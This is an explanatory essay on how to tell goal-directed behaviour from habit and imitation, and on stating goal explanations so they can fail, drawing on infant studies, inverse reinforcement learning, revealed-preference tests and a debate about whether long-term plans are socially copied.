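# Telling goal pursuit from imitation and habit, and what would count against a goal explanation

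## Goals, habits and copied behaviour

Behaviour is goal-directed when an individual does it because it wants some outcome and expects the behaviour to help bring it about. Psychologists and biologists contrast this with habit, in which a familiar situation triggers a learned response, and with imitation, in which an individual copies what it has seen another do. All three can look identical from the outside. A person who courts someone for months, a rat that presses a lever for food and a chimpanzee that knocks on a trunk to attract a mate all seem to be pursuing a goal, but each might be repeating what worked before or copying others. Much of the research therefore looks for circumstances in which these explanations predict different behaviour, in order to establish what would count against a goal explanation.

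A driver named Jim pushes his turn signal lever. One explanation is a chain of purposes. Jim signals to warn the drivers around him that he is moving one lane to the right. He wants that lane because it leads to the next exit, and he wants the exit because it is on the quickest way to work. He goes to work to earn money, which he spends on things that help him get what he wants for its own sake, such as food and a partner.

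A chain of situations, each triggering the next act, could also explain the same push. Middle-class adults have jobs, so at some point Jim got one. People with jobs go to work on workdays, so he set off this morning. Commuters get into the exit lane when they near their exit, and drivers push the lever when they change lanes. Jim doesn't need to have the later steps in mind at any point in this chain.

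On an ordinary workday, Jim's drive to work fits a goal explanation and a habit explanation equally well. One Saturday he sets out to see his friend Bob, who lives many exits past Jim's work on the same freeway. Jim takes the exit for work and is pulling onto the street where he works before he mutters "whoops, autopilot", makes a U-turn at the next light and heads for Bob's house. Taking the exit served no purpose he had that morning, but it is what we would expect if each situation on the route prompts his usual next move. His "whoops" counts against the idea that he secretly wanted a look at the office. The same drive also includes goal pursuit, since Jim turned around when he noticed that he was not on the way to where he wanted to be.

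### Four explanations

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines a goal as a representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to realise. Someone can have a goal and still act on autopilot, as Jim did, so goal pursuit needs a stricter definition. Goal pursuit is behaviour currently controlled by a representation of an outcome, by how much the individual wants that outcome, and by the individual's beliefs about what brings it about. Someone who picks up an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and expects rain is pursuing a goal. She would leave it at home if the forecast changed or she no longer minded getting wet.

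The definition is close to two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for animals and that Okasha (2022) discusses in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. An action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and to the causal relation between action and outcome. Okasha finds the causal criterion too demanding, because an animal might act from something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which of its actions causes which reward. He would rather call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other kind of explanation is feasible, and he admits that this is vaguer. The vagueness is a serious drawback when testing whether a goal explanation is wrong, because an experimenter can show that a rat fails Dickinson's criteria but would find it much harder to show that behaviour isn't "sufficiently flexible".

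A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. During a power cut, for example, people walk into a dark room and flip the light switch even though they know the power is off. De Houwer (2019) points out in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* that saying a situation drives a behaviour also means saying that no representation of a goal does. Calling a behaviour a habit therefore makes a negative claim about its causes. This claim is difficult to establish, because a person who persists after one outcome has lost its value may be pursuing another that nobody thought of.

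Imitation is doing something because you saw someone else do it. For example, a visitor imitates others when she takes off her shoes at the door because everyone ahead of her did. She doesn't need to know whether the custom protects the carpet or honours the host.

An as-if goal is an outcome that a behaviour serves because natural selection or culture preserved the behaviour, without the individual representing that outcome. A cook who always boils kidney beans hard because her family always has protects her guests from a toxin she may never have heard of. Okasha's biological example is the worker honeybee, which eats eggs that other workers have laid. Biologists sometimes say that the bee behaves as if it wanted the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha thinks the bee has no such want, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid; the "goal" is the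 evolutionary function of egg-eating. He still defends this way of speaking as useful, provided that nobody mistakes an explanation of why the behaviour evolved for an explanation of what produces it in the bee.

### What a copier copies

"Imitation" covers at least three things, which differ in how much of a goal they require. Suppose a father opens a jar of jam by tapping the lid on the counter and then twisting it. A child who copies his movements taps and twists, even if the lid is already loose. A child who copies the result, which researchers call emulation, opens the jar in any way that works. A child who adopts his goal wants the jam, and may leave the jar alone if another one is already open in the fridge.

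Experiments show how much infants' copying depends on what the demonstrator (the individual being copied) appears to be aiming at. Lopes, Melo and colleagues describe two of these experiments in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*. Carpenter and colleagues (2005) let infants of 14 and 18 months watch an adult move a toy mouse across a table with a hop or a slide. The infants were much less likely to reproduce the hop or slide when the mouse ended up in a little house than when there was no house. Getting the mouse inside looks like the adult's goal when there is a house, but without one the movement itself does. Gergely and colleagues (2002) had an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead. Of the infants who saw her do this with her hands free, 69% used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who saw her do it while her hands were occupied holding a blanket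 around herself.

Lopes and colleagues built a model that yields both patterns. It scores every available action in three ways: by the observer's own preferences, which favour saving energy (*B*); by how well the action reproduces the end result that the observer saw (*E*); and by how well it serves the goal that the observer attributes to the demonstrator (*I*). The final score is a weighted sum,

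$$Q = \lambda_B Q_B + \lambda_E Q_E + \lambda_I Q_I,$$

in which the three weights add up to one. The inference of a goal works by elimination. If two actions would both have led to the same state and the demonstrator chose one of them, then "reach that state by this action" is a more probable goal than "reach that state", because the other action would have done just as well. The forehead counts as part of the goal when the hands were free and drops out of it when they were not.

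In the simulations, the model matched the behaviour with the mouse unless the weight on the end result was close to zero. This makes the interpretation coherent, because an observer who reasoned this way would copy as the infants did. It does not show that infants reason this way, because the modellers chose the weights and the list of possible actions.

The failed-attempt task further separates the three kinds of copying. *The SocialAI school*, a framework that draws on developmental psychology, describes a task in which an adult tries to do something and fails, and children then do what the adult was trying to do. The children see no successful result to reproduce, and copying the adult's exact movements would only reproduce the failure. The natural explanation is that they adopt the adult's goal. A child might also discover the result by playing with the object, so the comparison with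 children who saw no attempt matters.

### Origin and control

A further distinction, between where a behaviour came from and what steers it now, causes most of the confusion. Suppose a man learned to make lentil soup by copying everything his aunt did, down to the pinch of cumin at the end. Years later he cooks it to please a guest. She dislikes cumin, so he leaves it out the next time, and when she still only picks at the soup, he makes something else.

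The soup originated in imitation, but goal pursuit controlled how the cook made it on the evening of the dinner. He cooked it for its effect on the guest and changed it when that effect didn't come. Calling the soup imitation therefore describes its origin correctly but doesn't show that the cook had no goal. The reverse can also happen. Jim may have chosen his route to work carefully, with a map, and then followed it on Saturday out of habit. Goals themselves can have a social origin. Molinaro and Collins use the term "goal contagion" for the spread of goals from one person to an observer, and they mention someone who decides to become a doctor after seeing others pursue such goals. Schmied goes further in the forum essay *social agency*, arguing that long-term planning is itself a set of socially learned patterns.

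*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that keeps the origin of behaviour fixed and varies how the behaviour is controlled. Artificial agents searched a ten-by-ten grid with walls for rewards worth 25, 50 or 75 points. They searched alongside an expert for ten rounds and alone for ten more. The copying agents combined their own choices with a tendency to take whichever step brought them closest to the expert, without inferring what the expert wanted. Some had only cached values, which are stored estimates of how good each move has proved in a given place. Others also learned where each move leads, and used this to rehearse moves in simulation between real ones.

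After the expert left, the copiers with only cached values did worse than agents with cached values that had never had an expert to follow, while the copiers that could plan kept improving. When the experimenters swapped the values of two reward sites, the planners' performance dropped at first and then recovered, while the others' collapsed again. Whether following an expert led to brittle or adaptable behaviour therefore depended on whether the agent could also plan. What the agents copied mattered too. In a variant where the agent added a bonus to the value of each move it saw the expert make, even agents without planning held their level after the expert left. These results come from simulated agents, and the authors leave the test in people to future work.

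How people learn a behaviour seems to affect how flexibly they use it. *Social learning leads to inflexible strategy use in children across three societies* compares German children with BaYaka and Bandongo children from the Republic of the Congo. On two problem-solving tasks, children in all three groups stuck to a strategy more often when they had learned it from a demonstration than when they had found it by trial and error. On two navigation tasks, only the German children showed this effect. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people will adapt copied behaviour as soon as they need to. The copied strategies are not necessarily habits, though, because a child may well suppose that an adult who demonstrates one method has a reason for it.

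Whether people pursue a goal or just follow a procedure may depend in part on what others teach them. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) ran an experiment in which each generation of participants instructed the next. Participants more often passed on procedures when the environment was stable. When it varied, they tended to pass on which outcomes were valuable and what caused what. Although both kinds of instruction are learned from others, knowing the aim and the causes gives a learner a basis for pursuing the goal when the usual steps stop working, which knowing only the steps does not.

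Copying can also depend on outcomes from the start. *On the origin of the reward function* recounts an experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues in which children watched a video of someone attacking a doll. Compared with children who had watched no video, those who then saw the attacker rewarded were more aggressive towards the doll, and those who saw the attacker punished were less aggressive. *Optimistic biases in observational learning of value* reports that budgerigars imitate acts they see rewarded, and do so less when the consequences they observe are not salient. Plain mimicry of movements does not explain this sensitivity. But seeing the reward might only have raised a stored value for the act, and the bird would then keep performing it after it stopped wanting the food. The finding therefore doesn't show whether a goal or a habit now controls the act.

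### What each explanation predicts

Months of courtship are an example of non-myopic behaviour, which involves a sacrifice now for a later benefit. Such behaviour can result from foresight, which means choosing by representing a future outcome, but an employee whose firm enrolled her in a pension scheme is saving for old age without foresight if she never thinks about the scheme.

Four changes in circumstances help to distinguish the explanations. Of these, devaluation, which makes the outcome less wanted, separates goal pursuit from habit most sharply. According to Shea (2008), the goal-directed system is marked by immediate and high sensitivity to this loss of value, while the habit system adjusts only after considerable experience of failing to get the reward. How soon the behaviour declines is therefore as important as whether it declines.

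How a person or animal responds to a blocked route is weaker evidence about goals than it seems. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose views Okasha reviews, saw a mark of goal-directedness in a system's ability to reach its goal by different paths and stay on course when disturbed. But *Portia* spiders appear to survey the terrain carefully and then make long detours towards prey they can no longer see, and experiments trace this to a rule of thumb about whether there are horizontal lines in their field of vision. People sometimes give up when they meet an obstacle, which does not prove that they had no goal.

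Removing the example to copy tests only how the behaviour originated. If the behaviour never appears without a demonstrator, imitation was needed to start it, but as the lentil soup example shows, we can infer little from this about what controls the behaviour afterwards. For the same reason, the table below has no separate columns for emulation and the adoption of another's goal. While someone is working towards a copied result or an adopted goal, the predictions for goal pursuit apply to the first three changes, and imitation affects the prediction only for the last.

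| Change | Goal pursuit | Habit | Copying of movements | As-if goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome loses its worth | Declines at once, before any new experience of the action's result | Continues, and weakens only after repeated disappointment | Continues as long as the demonstrator sets the example | Continues; selection or culture may change it over generations |
| The action stops working | Stops or changes once the individual learns of it | Persists for a time, then fades | Persists while others keep doing it | Persists wherever the usual cue is present |
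| The usual route is blocked | Tries another route, even a new one, or gives up if the cost is too high | Repeats the old response, or switches to another learned one | Stalls until someone shows another way | Detours only as far as an evolved or inherited rule allows |
| There was nobody to copy | Can appear, if the individual can work out or discover the means | Can appear, after enough practice of its own | Does not appear | Appears if selection preserved it, but not if culture did |

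## Stating a goal explanation so that it can fail

A goal explanation makes definite predictions only once we specify the goal. Suppose Ana gets up early every morning to catch the 7:02 train. A neighbour explains that she wants a seat and that the 7:20 is always full. The railway then adds carriages to the 7:20, leaving plenty of empty seats, but Ana still catches the 7:02. The neighbour could reply that Ana hasn't heard about the extra carriages, or that she must like a quiet half hour at her desk. Either might be true, but if he can always add another reply of this kind, no choice of train would count against his claim that Ana has a goal.

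### Every behaviour maximises something

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes that an individual prefers. It is tempting to say that someone has a goal if what she does maximises a utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), points out that this condition excludes nothing. Let *h* be the history of everything that has happened to an individual so far, and let *a* be something it could do next. Then define

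$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the individual would in fact do } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The individual scores 1 at every step and would score less for any other behaviour, so whatever it does is optimal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which argues against Shah's wider conclusion, gives the example of a creature that just twitches around and perfectly maximises a function that rewards each twitch as it happens. Jim, who took the exit for work on a Saturday, likewise maximised a function that gave him a point for taking it.

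We can't use such a function to predict anything, because we would have to know what the individual does in every situation before we could write the function down. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The *Comment* accepts this conclusion but objects that Shah misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

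Consistency becomes informative once we restrict what the utility function may depend on. Suppose a passenger pays £1 to swap her window seat for an aisle seat, £1 to swap the aisle seat for one by the door, and £1 to swap that for her old window seat. If her utility depends only on her seat and her money, and she prefers more money to less, no utility function fits her choices, because she has paid £3 to end up in her original seat. If her utility may depend on the whole history of swaps, a function that ranks making those three swaps highest fits them.

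*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), by jbkjr, treats something as an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Shah raised a related problem in a comment, asking why a goal that fits an agent's behaviour in the circumstances we have observed should also fit its behaviour in new ones. jbkjr replied that we can require the attributed goal to predict behaviour in new circumstances too, but agreed that we then need further assumptions about how the agent works.

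### Separating the goal from the skill

Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which states what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of her skill, biases and mistakes. Now compare two players who make exactly the same moves:

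- A good planner wants to win, and plays the move that best serves winning.
- An anti-planner wants to lose, but always plays the move that serves its goal worst, which is the move that best serves winning.

In symbols, the anti-planner −*p* treats any reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, so that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Any goal, not just the two opposites, fits the behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores goals and produces that behaviour.

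Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify a person's goal. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the chess player wants to win or lose. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner always outputs what she does. In another, her planner takes the largest immediate reward, and her reward function rewards whatever she does, which is Shah's function again. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

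The paper also argues that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than these absurd ones. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible account.

People nevertheless often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we must share assumptions about goals and rationality that we did not get from observing behaviour. These assumptions can be useful if we state them openly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies that estimate how people plan from tasks in which the researchers already know what the people want. One study estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. We could similarly offer the chess player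 a large prize for winning. If she then wins, she was probably losing on purpose before. But this inference assumes that she wants the prize, which we didn't learn from her chess.

### What to fix beforehand

Ana's neighbour could state his explanation as follows. Ana wants a seat, and would rather sleep longer if she can get one on either train. She knows which trains have empty seats. She can catch either the 7:02 or the 7:20, and both get her to work on time. She is thinking only about that morning's journey, and she picks the wrong train at most one morning in ten. He must therefore predict that Ana will switch to the 7:20 once she has heard about the extra carriages. If he had left open the outcome she wants, her beliefs, her options, her time horizon or her error rate, he could explain away her failure to switch.

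The *outcome* needs to include what the individual would give up for it. If the neighbour had mentioned only the seat, both trains would serve Ana's goal equally well, and her staying on the 7:02 would tell us nothing. We also need to say whether she values the outcome itself or the steps towards it. A hiker who climbs to a summit may care only about the summit, or she may enjoy every stretch of the way up. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the exact limit on telling these apart. Even if we know how someone's actions change her situation, how much she discounts the future and how random her choices are, behaviour can't distinguish a reward function *r* from

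$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

Here *s* is her present situation, *s′* is the one that follows when she does *a*, *β* is her discount factor, and *Φ* is any assignment of values to situations. She loses on leaving a situation whatever she gained by entering it, so the extra terms never change which course of action is best.

A change of environment can distinguish between goals that explain the same behavior. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects determines their rewards up to a constant. For instance, if a rockfall closes the last stretch, the hiker who cares only about the summit will stay at home, while the one who enjoys the walk may still set out. This result assumes that the person observed plans well, so it doesn't help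 distinguish a planner from an anti-planner.

*Beliefs* matter because people with the same goal act differently if they disagree about what leads to it. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from behaviour, but only if they hold the goal fixed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a player serving in a game, for whom winning counts as 1 and losing as 0. Since we know what the server wants, we can infer from her choices what she expects to happen.

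We may know a system's goal and still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is the best average result, and it knows the exact success rates so far, 60% for treatment A and 40% for treatment B. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The system may believe that A will now work for 80% of these patients and B for 20%, or that A will work for 40% and B for 80%. Both beliefs match all the results so far, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

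Bellot and colleagues also prove that we can sometimes rule a choice out. Suppose that nine in ten patients already had that level of blood pressure whichever treatment they received, and that among them A worked for 80% and B for 30%. We don't know what the system believes about the remaining tenth, but even if it thinks that A would fail for all of them and B would succeed for all of them, it must expect A to work for 72% of patients overall and B for only 37%. If it chose B, we would have to give up the assumption that it wants good results, or that it knows how the treatments work, or that it chooses well. A goal explanation can therefore fail even if it doesn't specify every belief.

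The *options* must be ones that the individual has and knows about. If the 7:20 didn't stop at Ana's station, her failure to take it would show nothing about whether she wants to sleep longer. The explanation also needs a *time horizon*, because we can describe almost any loss today as an investment in something later. If Ana might be catching the early train to earn a promotion in ten years, nothing she does this year can refute the explanation. The neighbour would have to say when the benefit should arrive, or what would make her give up on it.

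The *rate of error* matters because anyone can oversleep or misread a timetable. Suppose Ana takes the 7:02 on eight of the ten mornings after she hears about the extra carriages. If her chance of picking the wrong train is one in ten each morning, and her mistakes on different days are independent, the chance of eight or more mistakes is less than one in two million. If the neighbour had allowed her a one-in-two chance of being wrong each morning, that figure would be about 5%, and he could more easily call the result bad luck, so he has to choose the rate before he counts.

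### Efficiency as evidence for a goal

We rarely state all this in everyday life, but we readily see some movements as aimed at something. Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), explain this with a "principle of rational action", which says that a goal explains an action if and only if we see the action as the most justifiable one available for reaching that goal, given the constraints of the situation. Changing the constraints therefore changes which action we should expect.

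The psychologists and their colleagues tested whether infants reason in this way. They repeatedly showed infants a small circle that reached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle, and then took the rectangle away. If the infants had merely got used to the jump, they should have found a new movement more surprising. If they saw the jump as a way around an obstacle, they should have expected the small circle to go straight across. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle still jumped, which suggests that they expected the straight path.

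The experiment shows what observers expect of something with a goal, but it doesn't show that anything on the screen has one. The circles were computer-animated, and the small one could easily have been made to go straight across in the test. The principle also demands too much of real people, who take needless detours because they are tired or don't know a shorter way. It is useful because a goal explanation can easily fail under it. If someone keeps jumping when she can see that the obstacle is gone, "she is trying to get to the other side" no longer explains the jump.

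### Rescuing an explanation after it fails

When Ana keeps taking the 7:02, her neighbour may revise his explanation rather than drop it. This is legitimate if the revision predicts something new that could turn out to be wrong, but the revision adds nothing if it only redescribes what Ana has already done.

He might say that she has a *false belief* and thinks the 7:20 is still full. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children start to explain behaviour this way when someone acts on a mistake and the action no longer makes sense given the real situation. The children still assume the action is rational, and imagine a world in which it would be. The danger is that we can imagine such a world for almost any action. But Csibra and Gergely also note that once we attribute beliefs to people, we can influence their actions by telling them things. If Ana's neighbour tells her about the empty seats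 and she believes him, she should change trains. If she thanks him and still catches the 7:02, this repair has failed.

Ana may instead have *another goal*, such as travelling with a friend who takes the 7:02. If so, she should sleep longer while the friend is on holiday. Saying only that she must have wanted to be on the 7:02 for some reason would be less convincing, because that just restates her behaviour.

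A *hidden cost* leaves the original goal in place but adds something that outweighs it. Perhaps the 7:20 leaves from a platform at the top of a long staircase, and Ana has a bad knee. If so, we would expect her to take the 7:20 when it leaves from the near platform, or once her knee has healed. Economists and biologists often have good reason to look for hidden costs, since any observer can miss one. But an explanation becomes doubtful if it keeps needing new costs that each account for one failure and predict nothing else. Statistical comparison can penalize this extra flexibility.

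The most awkward repair is to say that the movement itself was the goal. Maybe Ana just likes catching the 7:02. This can be true, since people dance and perform rituals without trying to reach any particular place. But every sequence of movements fits the goal of making those movements, so this repair, like Shah's function, can fit any behavior.

In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) investigated when people give this explanation. Adults watched an animated character called Tim jump and slide from side to side. For some viewers, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, and Tim's movements put each ball into the box of the same colour. All 26 of these viewers said he intended to sort the balls, and none said he intended to make the movements. When Tim made the same movements in empty space, 50 of 102 viewers said the movements themselves were his intention.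 In a second experiment, Tim made these movements in empty space either on his own or while asleep and pushed about by a machine. Of the 30 viewers who saw him move on his own, 14 took the movements to be his goal, compared with none of the 30 who saw him asleep.

People therefore seem to treat movement as a goal mainly when an action looks intentional and doesn't efficiently achieve anything else. Schachner and Carey argue that this is reasonable. There are so many possible movement goals that each one is very improbable before we have seen anything, so an ordinary goal that fits the same movements is usually more probable. Viewers who chose the movement explanation also tended to make a prediction that fit it. Among those who had seen Tim move through empty space, 36 of the 43 who took the movements to be his goal expected him to continue the same left-right pattern. Only 15 of the 26 who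 thought he was after something else, such as an object above him, expected this, which is no better than chance.

A habit would also make someone repeat the same movements, so repetition alone doesn't justify this repair. Someone who wants to make a movement should make an effort to keep doing it when it becomes difficult. If Ana loves the early train for its own sake, she will set a second alarm when her first one breaks and decline a lift that would let her sleep in. If she catches it out of habit, we would expect her to be glad of the lift.

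### A worked example with prices

Economists have a test that specifies most of these things in advance. Suppose a buyer spends her fruit money on apples and pears in two different weeks, and the prices change in between.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | What it costs | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £10 | £8 |
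| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 she bought the basket with more pears, though she could have bought the one with more apples and had £2 left over for extra fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, she must strictly prefer the basket with more pears. In week 2 she bought the basket with more apples, though she could have bought the other with £2 to spare. She can't strictly prefer each basket to the other, so no single, stable utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

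This reasoning extends to any number of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that grew out of Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem. A set of purchases can come from maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle like this one, in which each choice beats the next, the last beats the first, and at least one comparison is strict.

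Afriat also proposed a measure of how inconsistent a buyer's purchases are, the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we pretend that she had only a fraction *e* of her money each week and find the largest *e* that removes the contradiction. Her £10 counts as 10*e*, and the rejected basket cost £8. As long as 10*e* is more than 8, her choices still imply that she prefers each basket to the other. At *e* = 0.8 the rejected basket is no longer strictly cheaper than her reduced budget, so the index is 0.8. Loosely speaking, we can still describe her as pursuing one consistent goal if we allow her to waste a fifth of her money. Whether that is too much depends on the error rate we chose beforehand.

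An index of 1 usually means that the purchases are consistent, but Murphy and Banerjee (2025), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, warn that it can also equal 1 when they are not. Suppose that in week 2 the buyer has £11 and takes 4 apples and 3 pears, although her week 1 basket would have cost only £8. In week 1 she had turned down 4 apples and 3 pears, which would have cost exactly her £10 budget. Her choices still contradict each other, but if we shrink her week 1 budget by even a penny, she can no longer afford the 4 apples and 3 pears that week and the contradiction disappears, so the index is still 1.

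A failed test doesn't prove that the buyer had no goal. She may have had guests in week 2 who love apples, in which case she should go back to pears when they leave and prices return to what they were. Or she may think that expensive fruit is better, since each week she bought more of whichever fruit cost more. Then she should buy more plums if a shop raises their price. We could also keep the goal explanation by dropping the assumption that she prefers more fruit to less, but then no purchase could count against it, because a buyer who is indifferent between all baskets can choose any of them.

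Passing the test proves even less. Suppose another shopper always spends half her money on each fruit, out of a habit she formed years ago and has never thought about since. With £10 she buys 5 apples and 2½ pears in week 1, and 2½ apples and 5 pears in week 2. Each week the other week's basket would have cost £12.50, so her choices never conflict and her index is 1.

She would pass at any other prices too, because her habit happens to maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. At given prices, this product is proportional to the amount she spends on apples multiplied by the amount she spends on pears, which for a fixed total is largest when the two amounts are equal. Her purchases are therefore the same as those of someone who weighs up apples against pears every week. To find out whether she does, we would have to see what she buys after she stops liking pears. If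 she still spends half of her money on them, and isn't buying them for anyone else, habit is the better explanation.

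## The argument that plans are copied from other people

In an essay he wrote in 2023 and posted in 2026, Elias Schmied argues that long-term plans in general are patterns of behaviour learned from other people. In his view, people who study for a degree or save for a house are running through these patterns, not working out what would lead to the future they want. They are similar to the shopper who buys exactly what a careful planner would buy by always spending half her money on each fruit.

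Schmied argues that humans never develop a general ability to plan. He thinks that what we call planning is many separate behaviours, and that people don't, fundamentally, learn them by finding out how well each one serves their goals. He is disputing a common view of how planning develops, in which reflexes grow into rules of thumb and then into a general ability to plan.

Schmied illustrates this with an example from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes had described ordering a prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, as an example of foresight, in which the brain uses its model of the world to make a plan. Schmied suspects a simpler process, in which the person has learned from others to respond to thoughts of food by ordering it far in advance. On this account, the person vividly imagines only the eating, and connects the order to it through a sentence they have picked up, roughly "if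 I order food, it will arrive in a week". Schmied likes cake too, but he has never thought of ordering food a week ahead, and he thinks this is because he never learned that he could.

He gives four main reasons for thinking that other long-term plans are like this:

- People can't learn from outcomes that arrive long after the behaviour that caused them.
- When he watches his own thoughts, he finds only simple patterns that his immediate situation triggers.
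- People are inflexible where someone who really planned would not be.
- People copy those who succeed, so over thousands of years the patterns that happened to serve goals have spread.

Schmied adds that his account is simpler because it doesn't need a planning process in addition to the copied patterns. But it needs a separate pattern for every sort of plan people carry out, so we can't tell which account is simpler without knowing how many patterns there are.

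He also concedes a lot. He says that he barely knows the relevant fields and has left out most of his hedges to get the point across. He accepts that people have very general ways of dealing with their immediate surroundings, and even that someone can imagine how it would feel to have her dream job, want it for that reason, and work backwards to a plan for getting it. He thinks people build this ability out of stories they have learned about how to live, and that it is less general than it looks. But working backwards from a wanted outcome is goal pursuit, wherever the person learned to do it, so by accepting that people can do this, he gives up much of what the essay first seems to claim.

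### Learning from outcomes that come late

Someone who calls a bakery on Monday to order a cake does thousands of other things before it arrives a week later. If the brain simply strengthened whatever came before a reward, it is hard to see how it could single out the call. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Schmied thinks the brain doesn't solve it for long delays, and that long-term plans can therefore come only from other people.

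One reader replied that if he were locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire, he would get better at the game with nobody to copy. Schmied agreed, because a solitaire player soon finds out whether a move was good. He denies only that people can learn unaided when feedback is slow. Still, the example shows that people can improve a strategy of several moves without a demonstrator, so the premise depends on how long a delay people can handle when learning alone, which experiments on delayed reward could test.

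Another reader suggested two ways people might handle a long delay before a reward. Someone carrying out a plan keeps thinking about it, so it is still in her mind when the reward comes. She might also find that reasoning works well for short plans and come to rely on it for longer ones. Schmied answered that "reasoning" needs a more specific description, and that keeping a plan in mind presupposes that she already has one. This is a fair reply if we want to know how she invented the plan. But someone who tries a copied plan, thinks about it for a month and then sees it succeed can learn from the late outcome.

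The premise also isn't enough to establish Schmied's conclusion, because people don't have to learn every connection from reward. Suppose Nadia wants a cake for Saturday and the baker tells her that he needs five days' notice. She can count back and order on Monday, even if she has never ordered a cake or seen anyone do it. If he had said two days, she could have waited until Thursday. Schmied asks how people could acquire such knowledge in the first place. Nadia learned how much notice was needed from the baker, but she didn't copy her plan from him.

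### Plans that people describe

Schmied became interested in the subject in August and September 2022, when he was trying hard to understand his own mind. He began watching what happened whenever he felt an impulse that might count as long-term planning. He found only patterns that seemed to be triggered by whatever was on his mind at that moment.

A reader offered his own recent planning as a counterexample. He needed a visa to live in the UK, so he compared the kinds available and chose the one that suited him best. To get it he had to be in a certain place at a certain time, and he had other travel to fit in, so he worked out when he needed the visa and asked his supervisor whether he could graduate on a particular day. He read earlier applicants' accounts on Reddit, estimated his chance of success, and decided it was high enough not to pursue another route. He wrote the application for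 officials he believed would mark it against a fixed list of criteria rather than by overall impression.

Schmied replied that the applicant had become capable of this by absorbing many ideas about how the world works and what to try, and that he had absorbed them because he wanted to be a diligent or clever person. "You need a visa to live in the UK" was once just a string of words the applicant heard somewhere. Schmied has often heard the name of the capital of the Congo too, but couldn't recall it offhand, because knowing it was never part of who he wanted to be.

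This may well be how the applicant came to know about visas, but it doesn't explain why he asked to graduate on that day. His account suggests that he chose the date because of when he needed the visa. If so, we would expect him to have asked for a different date had he needed the visa a month later. His example is therefore about what controlled the plan, which Schmied's reply about its origin doesn't address.

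Neither man's introspection settles the matter. Schmied could be planning without noticing, since a brain process need not feel like anything. The applicant could have followed prompts from websites and officials and turned them into a tidy plan when he told the story. But we could check parts of the applicant's story, such as whether he moved his graduation date when his other dates moved, while Schmied's feeling that there is no planner inside him leaves us with nothing to check.

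### Goals that people neglect

Schmied finds people much less flexible than planners should be. They stick with what they have and change their minds mostly when something socially important happens to them. When someone fails to do what would serve his goal, observers say that he has the goal but suffers from a bias. Schmied suggests that once observers have explained enough failures this way, we should consider the possibility that he was never planning.

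*Humans are not automatically strategic* (Anna Salamon, 2010) gives more detailed examples. Some people spend years training for a career "to make money" but never spend a few hours comparing salaries. Others type with two fingers for hours every day but don't try a typing course. Salamon thinks people do have goals in a limited sense: they tell stories about what they are aiming for, look for activities that fit the role they see themselves in, and sometimes feel glad when they succeed. But they don't automatically ask how they would recognise success, find out how others achieved it, or test unfamiliar methods.

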